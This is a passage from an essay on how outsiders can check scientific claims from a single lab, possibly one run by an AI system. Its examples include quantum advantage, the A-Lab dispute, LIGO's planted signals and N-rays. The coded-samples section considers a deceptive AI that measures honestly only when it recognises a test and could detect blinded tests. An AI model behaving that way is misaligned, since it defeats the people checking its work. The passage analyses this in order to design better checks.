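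IBM had also disputed the 10,000 years at once, as Fortune (2019) reported. Faster simulations followed, including the one in *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (2021) and several that Kshetrimayum and colleagues review:

| Year | Conventional computer | Time for Sycamore's hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google's estimate | 10,000 years |
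| 2019 | IBM's estimate | 2.5 days |
| 2021 | Sunway supercomputer | Under a week |
| 2021 | 512 graphics processors | About 15 hours |
| 2024 | 1,432 graphics processors | 86.4 seconds, for three million strings |

These simulations refuted Google's claim that no conventional computer could keep up with Sycamore. They also made it easier to check Google's other claim, that the chip had worked as reported, because anyone who can simulate a circuit can score the chip's strings. The Sunway team could check circuits of up to 14 cycles, or rounds of operations, in minutes, but the hardest circuits had 20.

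Google had sole access to this kind of quantum supremacy experiment for only about two years. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), which is critical of Google, notes that a Chinese team repeated the experiment in 2021 on its own processor, Zuchongzhi.

By 2026 people could rent a suitable machine. In *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*, Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 61 qubits of an IBM chip through its ordinary cloud service. They collected a million strings in 19 seconds and estimated that Frontier, one of the fastest supercomputers, would need about 110 years to do the same. They say that most users without special expertise could easily repeat this. The full circuit is still as hard to check as Sycamore's was, because calculating one ideal probability would take Frontier about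 two days, and a million would take roughly 5,000 years. Sedrakyan and colleagues instead relied on patches and on circuits run forwards and then backwards, which should return the starting string, and the two methods gave matching scores.

### Has anyone repeated Quantum Echoes?

In October 2025 Google announced a result designed to avoid the problem with strings. In *Quantum Echoes*, its Willow chip runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and reads another qubit. If nothing were disturbed, the qubits would return to their starting state and the result would be exactly 1. The disturbance changes the average over many runs to a number that depends on the details of the circuit, which physicists call an out-of-time-order correlator. A *second-order* echo goes through the loop twice.

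Any two accurate machines should get the same number for the same circuit, which is why Mi and Kechedzhi call the result verifiable. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*, make this a formal requirement for what they call reproducible quantum advantage. The output must have the same value, to within a stated accuracy, every time anyone runs the experiment. Echoes can meet this requirement, unlike strings.

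Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years to calculate the second-order echo of one 65-qubit circuit, while the experiment took 2.1 hours. The evidence that the 65-qubit results are right is therefore again indirect. Google Quantum AI's *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025) infers their accuracy from circuits of up to 40 qubits, which conventional computers could still simulate exactly. At 40 qubits, the chip's signal-to-noise ratio was 3.9, so its typical error was about a quarter of the normal variation between circuits. The ratio was 1.1 for the best approximate classical method and would be about 0.7 for random numbers.

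If two machines were both this accurate and made unrelated errors, their results in a successful replication would typically differ by about 0.36 times the variation between circuits. Two unrelated sets of numbers would differ by about 1.4 times that variation, so fifty circuits would easily be enough to tell the two cases apart.

Nobody appears to have published such a test by early December 2026, almost fourteen months after the announcement. Within days of the announcement, *Understanding Google Echoes* (2025) complained that Google called the result verifiable without having tried it on another quantum computer. It suggested using IBM's Heron chip, but noted that the layout of Heron's qubits might make the test difficult.

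The IBM chip that Sedrakyan and colleagues rented removes that obstacle. It has 120 qubits on a square grid like Willow's, and its typical error per two-qubit operation is 0.19%, compared with about 0.15% for Willow. But the chips have different basic operations, and it takes three of IBM's two-qubit operations to reproduce one of Google's. An exact copy of Google's circuits would therefore have about three times as many steps and accumulate far more error. Google chose circuits that suited its own chip, as any laboratory would, and this made them harder for others to run.

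Conventional computers may be the first to check Google's results independently. Bermejo and colleagues acknowledge that such computers might be able to simulate first-order echoes, and *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D* (2026) gives a fast method for cases where the qubits form a single line. No fast method is known for second-order echoes. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), a survey from October, still finds strong evidence that echoes are hard to simulate under the right conditions. Much of this evidence comes from Google, which says it spent about ten person-years trying nine classical methods. Bermejo and all four co-authors also list Google as an affiliation. If an outsider finds a fast method, Google will lose its claim to have beaten conventional computers, but anyone will be able to check its numbers.

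IBM instead builds the checks into the computation. Its researchers and colleagues at the University of Chicago start with a circuit that a conventional computer can simulate, then add operations that make it hard to simulate. Extra qubits flag errors while the circuit runs, and the team discards the flagged runs. The team then uses the remaining runs and the easy version of the circuit to calculate a minimum accuracy for the hard one. This is a good defence against a noisy machine, but it doesn't protect a reader against a dishonest company, because the company also reports the flags.

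Zhang (2026) says in the Chinese news report *IBM三项独立实验实现“量子优势”* that repeated runs for another of IBM's July results agreed across different hardware platforms. But Zhang also says that all three of IBM's experiments used its Heron R3 system, so the platforms may all have been IBM's.

### How close AI-run laboratories are

In late 2026, other laboratories seem able to repeat most AI-run experiments. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, but Google DeepMind describes these as expensive, suited to only some fields and still early in development. So far their robots mostly do familiar work faster. The automated chemistry system described earlier ran reactions that would each take a chemist half a day by hand, so one chemist could do a test of 42 reactions in 21 working days. The robots' speed helps the proposer search, but it doesn't prevent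 others from testing the result.

Access depends more on ownership. A company can keep its samples, raw data and control programs private, and a customer who buys time on its robots gets new data from the same instruments. Google DeepMind wants governments to share automated facilities with outside researchers, but it doesn't offer to share its own laboratory. It also expects building automated laboratories to cost more than any single institution can afford. If that is right, some fields may have only one or two facilities that can run the newest experiments, and premise 5 will depend on who owns them.

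AI currently designs experiments for people to run. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* describes a September 2026 review in *Nature* by an international team. In several areas of physics, AI has proposed experiments that give more precise results than human designs. The physicist Mario Krenn started this work as a student in Vienna, when Krenn's group could not work out how to arrange its equipment to show a particular quantum effect. Krenn described the available components mathematically, left a program searching through combinations overnight, and found a proposed solution in the morning.

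Like an explicit law, such a design can be used by another laboratory without the program that found it. It lists parts and their positions, and the parts are often ordinary lasers, lenses, mirrors and detectors. But a search can also start from parts that few people own. Krenn and colleagues have used a search to design gravitational-wave detectors that hardly anyone could afford to build, since they would need tunnels or tubes kilometres long.

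### Repeatable elsewhere, at a price

One reasonable objection is that premise 5 almost never fails outright. Money, time or permission could overcome four of the five reasons in the table, all except the one-off event. A rival matched Sycamore within two years, and people can now rent a comparable machine by the minute. A company that finds a valuable law also gives its competitors a reason to build what they need to test it.

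This is right about what is possible, and it means claims of permanent sole access deserve suspicion. But a possible test provides no evidence until somebody runs it. Quantum Echoes was a prominent claim by a company with wealthy rivals, and a second machine could settle the question with a few dozen circuits. Even so, more than a year seems to have passed without a published repeat. A law about how one industrial polymer ages would attract far less interest. People may also start relying on a law during the years before a second facility opens.

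The cost of testing matters even more if the proposer might be dishonest. A dishonest system would do best to propose a false law that is expensive to test, and a company might also favor laws that are expensive to test to protect its commercial lead. Funders and customers can counter this by asking for a version of the experiment that existing laboratories can run. Google, for instance, could publish echoes for circuits built from operations that its competitors' chips also perform well.

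## Partial substitutes for a second laboratory

When nobody else can repeat an experiment, outsiders can still take over part of it, such as by redoing the analysis or supplying the samples, while the proposer keeps control of the equipment. Each measure removes the need to trust the proposer on some points but not others. The best-documented cases mostly come from laboratories run by people, but an AI system's laboratory could have the same faults.

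### Releasing the raw data

The A-Lab in Berkeley tries to make compounds that calculations predict to be stable. Robots mix and heat powders, then record how the product scatters X-rays. Different crystal structures usually give different patterns of peaks, so software can check for the target by comparing the measured pattern with calculated ones. If the target is absent, the software can choose another recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (November 2023) that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

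Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the X-ray patterns in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They worked from plots in the paper's supplement, not from the original files. Their software could not pick out the dots that marked the measurements, so they rebuilt each pattern by adding the fitted curve to the plotted gap between curve and measurement. They found faults in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper classed as full successes, and some compounds had more than one:

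- For 18 compounds, the fitted curve matched the measurements very poorly, often missing strong peaks.
- For 8, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- For 24, nothing showed that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order, and a disordered version of the compound was already known.
- Another 3 were correctly identified compounds that other chemists had already reported.

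The third fault arises because the predicted crystals give every element its own positions, while in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. The databases behind the predictions leave this sharing out. In Mg₃NiO₄, for example, separate positions for magnesium and nickel would produce an extra peak in the diffraction pattern at about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. The size of the repeating unit also indicates random mixing. It is 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å in nickel oxide and 4.203 Å in the A-Lab's sample. By the standard rule that this size changes in proportion to the mixture, the sample is a random blend with about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the formula. Chemists have studied such blends for years.

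Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered the first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he published more data to support the identifications. He had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" of the X-ray data, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In January 2026, more than two years after the paper, Szymanski and colleagues published *Author Correction*, which explains that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. The amended paper now counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Its title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer contains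 the word "novel".

In the correction, the A-Lab team therefore concedes the main point about novelty. The two groups still disagree about how well the X-ray patterns identify the compounds. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* and use a stricter definition of success than the A-Lab team. They also tried to make 34 predicted compounds. Four formed previously unreported ordered structures, and ten formed disordered versions of the prediction. So the fault that Leeman and colleagues found in the A-Lab's results is common in predictions of this kind.

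This result supports releasing data. Outsiders used a few dozen published plots and ordinary software to overturn a robotic laboratory's main claim without ever visiting the laboratory. The original files, with the instrument settings, would have made the work easier and the conclusions firmer.

Reanalysing the released data could correct only the interpretation of the measurements. Some of the A-Lab's compounds contain both tin and antimony, which have 50 and 51 electrons and scatter X-rays almost identically, so no reanalysis of the patterns could show whether the two elements were ordered in the crystal. That would require examining the powder by another method. For another compound, Ba₆Ta₂Na₂V₂O₁₇, chemists elsewhere made a fresh sample and found that its atomic layers stack differently from what the A-Lab had reported. Released data also give little protection against a system that fabricates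 its readings skilfully.

### A second instrument at the same facility

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva is the only machine that can make Higgs bosons in quantity. Physicists built two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on its ring. Separate collaborations designed them around different magnets, and each analyses its own collisions. ATLAS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in *Observation of a new particle* (2012), and CMS announced it at the same time.

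Their measurements of its mass agreed well. From the collider's first run, ATLAS alone obtained 125.36 ± 0.41 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a figure that *Measurement of the Higgs boson mass* (2018) repeats, and CMS obtained 125.02 ± 0.30. These are standard uncertainties, so each has to be doubled for the comparison that metrologists use:

E_n = 0.34 / √(0.82² + 0.60²) = 0.33

According to *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in $pp$ Collisions* (2015), the two teams calibrated their detectors independently, except that both used the known mass of another particle, the Z boson, to set the energy scale. This shared input had a negligible effect. *Measurements of the Higgs boson production and decay rates* (2016) lists the errors the two have in common, which come from the theory of how often Higgs bosons should appear, parts of the theory of similar-looking processes, and part of the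 measurement of the number of collisions. The detectors also share the proton beams.

A more recent result shows how the same gap in theory can affect two experiments. The LHC produces top quarks, the heaviest known elementary particles, in pairs with their antiparticles. Its ATLAS and CMS experiments both recorded more pairs than expected close to the minimum energy needed to make a pair. *ATLAS and CMS measurements of the $t\bar{t}$ cross section* (2026) explains that none of the standard simulations available to either team included toponium, a state in which the quark and antiquark very briefly bind together. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), several earlier analyses had disagreed with the simulations in this region, and CMS found that adding a simple model of toponium could remove the disagreement.

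ATLAS and CMS both saw the excess, so a fault in one detector can't explain it. But their agreement doesn't show what caused it. CMS has noted that its data do not rule out an unknown particle instead of toponium, and both teams need the same difficult theory to tell the two apart. If physicists had trusted the simulations completely, the agreement would have looked like strong evidence for a new particle.

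CMS has also checked its own result. It first measured the excess in collisions that produced two electrons or muons. *Observation of a pseudoscalar excess at the top quark pair production threshold* (2025) gives the size as 8.8 picobarns (a unit for how often a process occurs), with an error of 1.2 upwards and 1.4 downwards. In August 2026, CMS found the excess again in collisions that produced only one electron or muon. *Observation of an excess at the top quark pair production threshold* (2026) calls this an independent confirmation, although the same collaboration recorded both sets of events with the same detector. The new size is 5.1 ± 0.9 picobarns, which gives an E_n of 1.1, so the two measurements disagree slightly. Differences in how the two analyses modelled ordinary top-quark production may account for some of the disagreement.

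Each detector cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs, far less than a second collider would have. In an AI system's laboratory, a second instrument would expose a faulty sensor for much less than the cost of a second laboratory. It would help against deception only if the system controlled neither the instrument nor its data.

### Planted signals

LIGO, which has two gravitational-wave detectors in the United States, tested its scientists by faking a discovery. A few chosen members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations could add false signals without telling anyone else, and they recorded what they had done in a sealed envelope. Joseph Weber's critics had earlier run a similar test, but they fed known pulses into their own detectors openly.

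On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared in both LIGO detectors and more weakly in Virgo, in Italy. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), a secret team had created it by moving the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would. To estimate how often noise alone could produce such a match, the analysts shifted one detector's record in time relative to another's by more than a wave needs to travel between them, so any remaining matches had to be accidental. After many such shifts, they concluded that noise would imitate this signal less than once in 7,000 years.

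The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011, they learned that the signal had been planted as a test. LIGO describes the exercise as a success because its scientists had found the signal and ruled out the alternatives.

They also wrongly thought that two black holes had merged and that the merger was in Canis Major, whereas the secret team had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else. Both mistakes came from the software that created the fake signal, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a reversed sign for one detector. Anyone who plants a known answer has to check that it is the one they intended.

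A planted signal tests everything from the mirrors onwards, including the people who analyze the data. According to slides from LIGO (2017), the possibility of a fake gave every scientist a reason to doubt the signal, whatever they hoped to find. When a real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, the physicist Keith Riles realized what it meant only after a colleague confirmed on a conference call that nobody had planted it.

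The method misses anything the fake signals don't imitate. In an earlier exercise, the secret team planted two signals, and the search for merging stars did not flag one of them, a short burst. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) notes that this search was not looking for bursts. Moving a mirror also can't show that a real gravitational wave would move it in the same way, and this gap in calibration leaves the experimenter's regress unresolved.

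### Ten coded samples

Outsiders can do something similar with a laboratory that they can't enter. They prepare samples whose contents they know, label them only with code numbers, and ask the system to identify them. Suppose each sample contains one of four materials, which the outsiders choose at random with equal probability. A system that guesses is right about one sample with probability 1/4, and about all ten with probability

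(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about 1 in a million. Even if the outsiders allow one mistake, a guesser passes only about once in 34,000 attempts. The samples must look and weigh the same, or the system can identify them without using the instrument under test.

Ten samples rule out guessing but are a much weaker test of a system that is usually right:

| Chance of identifying one sample correctly | Chance of identifying all ten |
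|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

After ten correct answers in a row, outsiders can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 26%. To be equally confident that it is below 5%, they need 59 in a row.

Coded samples also test only the system's measurements. If the system's furnace contaminates every crystal grown in it, the system can identify all the outsiders' samples correctly and still publish a false law about its own crystals.

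The most serious limit is that a deceptive system may measure honestly only when it recognises a test. It can then pass every time even if all the readings behind its law are false, because the coded samples show only that it can measure correctly, not that it did so for those readings. Even if it recognises only 95% of the coded samples and guesses the rest, it still passes all ten 68% of the time.

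Outsiders can make the samples harder to recognize by sending them through ordinary customers and mixing them with routine work. They can also hide the information a system would need to cheat. For example, they could hang pendulums of secret lengths in the laboratory and let the system do only the timing. To fake times that fit the false law T = 2.04√L, the system would need to know each length. But a system with a camera in the room could measure the lengths.

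### Moving the procedure

If the obstacle is an intricate procedure rather than a unique machine, the proposer can send the procedure to other laboratories. Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues tried a version of this in a search for organic laser materials, reported in *Science* in 2024. Five laboratories around the world found 21 candidate materials, according to an Axios article that Human Progress reposted in *Self Driving Labs Are the New AI Asset*. Robots at several sites made and tested molecules, and an AI planner in the cloud used the results to choose what to make next.

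The laboratories divided the work and did not systematically repeat one another's experiments. Dividing the work still gives some protection, because a laboratory that receives a molecule from another can check what it is before measuring it. But all the laboratories depended on the same planner, which chose the molecules they studied, although it couldn't change the light those molecules gave off.

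Robert Rauschen and colleagues came closer to replication in *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability* (2024). They wrote the steps of several reactions as computer code and ran the code on four kinds of robotic equipment in laboratories in Glasgow and Vancouver. The robots made the expected products.

Running a procedure on other equipment can expose a leaking valve or an impure batch of chemicals at the first site, but not a mistake in the instructions. If the code for measuring a pendulum's length measures to the top of the ball instead of its center, every robot that runs it will repeat the error. A second laboratory can reduce this danger by copying the steps for making the sample but writing its own measurement procedure.

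### Testing another consequence of the law

An explicit law often implies something that people can check with ordinary instruments. Suppose an AI system runs the only press that can squeeze ice hard enough to study its melting point, and it reports that ice melts at −0.010P °C, where P is the extra pressure in atmospheres. Thermodynamics links this law to how much water expands when it freezes, which anyone can measure without the press.

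The link comes from imagining an engine that runs on a kilogram of water:

1. The water freezes under an extra pressure ΔP and expands by a volume ΔV, pushing the load outwards. The ice then melts without the extra pressure. Over the whole cycle, the engine does work equal to ΔP × ΔV.
2. Melting takes in an amount of heat L at the absolute temperature T. Freezing gives out heat at a slightly lower temperature, T − ΔT, because pressure lowers the melting point. The best possible engine between these two temperatures turns a fraction ΔT/T of the heat into work, which is L × ΔT/T.
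3. The two expressions describe the same work, so ΔT = T × ΔV × ΔP / L.

A kilogram of water expands by about 0.0906 litres, or 9.06 × 10⁻⁵ cubic metres, when it freezes. Melting takes 334,000 joules, T is 273 kelvins, and one atmosphere is 101,325 pascals. The formula then gives

ΔT = 273 × 9.06 × 10⁻⁵ × 101,325 / 334,000 = 0.0075 °C

for each atmosphere, not 0.010. For the system's law to be right, water would have to expand by about 12% instead of 9%, or ice would have to melt with a quarter less heat. A measuring jug and a simple calorimeter are enough to rule out both.

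The physicist James Thomson made this calculation in 1849, before anyone had measured the effect. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, confirmed it the next year by squeezing ice and water to about 17 atmospheres.

A test like this checks only part of the law. If the system had reported −0.0075P, that formula would have passed, because the calculation uses measurements made at ordinary pressure. But the formula gives a melting point of −15.5 °C at about 2,070 atmospheres, where the true value is −22 °C. The theory used in the test must also come from somewhere other than the system. Thermodynamics is already well tested, but there may be no well-tested theory to use for a law about an unfamiliar material.

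### Outsiders at the controls

The proposer can also let outsiders into the laboratory to inspect the equipment or run it themselves. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, that supposedly made a faint spark or a glowing screen slightly brighter. Several other French laboratories reported seeing N-rays, but many physicists abroad saw nothing.

In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in Nancy. The experimenters were using an aluminium prism to spread out the N-rays and reading off the positions of the brightest points. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark. They kept reporting the same positions, although there should have been nothing to find without the prism. Wood described the visit in *Nature*, and interest in N-rays soon collapsed.

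Wood's visit exposed an error that several supposedly independent laboratories had missed, because they too had judged tiny changes in brightness by eye. He succeeded because he could interfere with the equipment without warning the operators, whereas on a guided tour he would have seen a spectroscope that appeared to work.

Visitors can also bring coded samples. In 1988 *Nature* sent three investigators to the Paris-area laboratory of Jacques Benveniste, an immunologist who had reported that an antibody solution stayed active after being diluted until almost certainly no antibody was left. The effect appeared when the staff knew which tubes were which and disappeared when the visitors coded them. Benveniste rejected the investigators' conclusion and attacked their methods.

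Visitors to a laboratory run by an AI system would learn most by disconnecting the system. They could attach their own computer to the instrument, read its output before the system's software processes it, and bring their own reference objects for calibration. They should also choose the experiments, since a system that chose them could avoid conditions where its law fails.

Having outsiders inspect the original laboratory takes skilled people and the owner's consent, which a company with trade secrets may refuse. Visitors can also overlook a fault they didn't think to look for, and they learn little about what happens after they leave. Regular unannounced visits would help with the last problem.

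No single measure catches every kind of error, but some catch errors that others miss. For example, released data let outsiders check the analysis, while coded samples test the measurements that produced the data.

| Measure | What people must still trust | Cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing raw data | That the readings are genuine and complete | Low: storage and some expert time | Faulty instruments, wrong samples, skilful fabrication |
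| Second instrument and team | The shared facility, theory and simulations | High, but well below a second facility | Faults in whatever both instruments rely on |
| Planted signals and coded samples | That the system treats tests like its other work | Low to moderate | Honest behaviour only under test; faults in the system's own samples |
| Moving the procedure | The instructions and any shared planning software | Moderate if suitable robots exist | Mistakes in the instructions |
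| Testing another consequence | The theory that links it to the law | Usually low | Errors in parts of the law that the consequence doesn't involve |
| Outside operators or inspectors | The equipment between visits, and any software left running | Moderate, and the owner must agree | Faults nobody thinks to look for; later changes |
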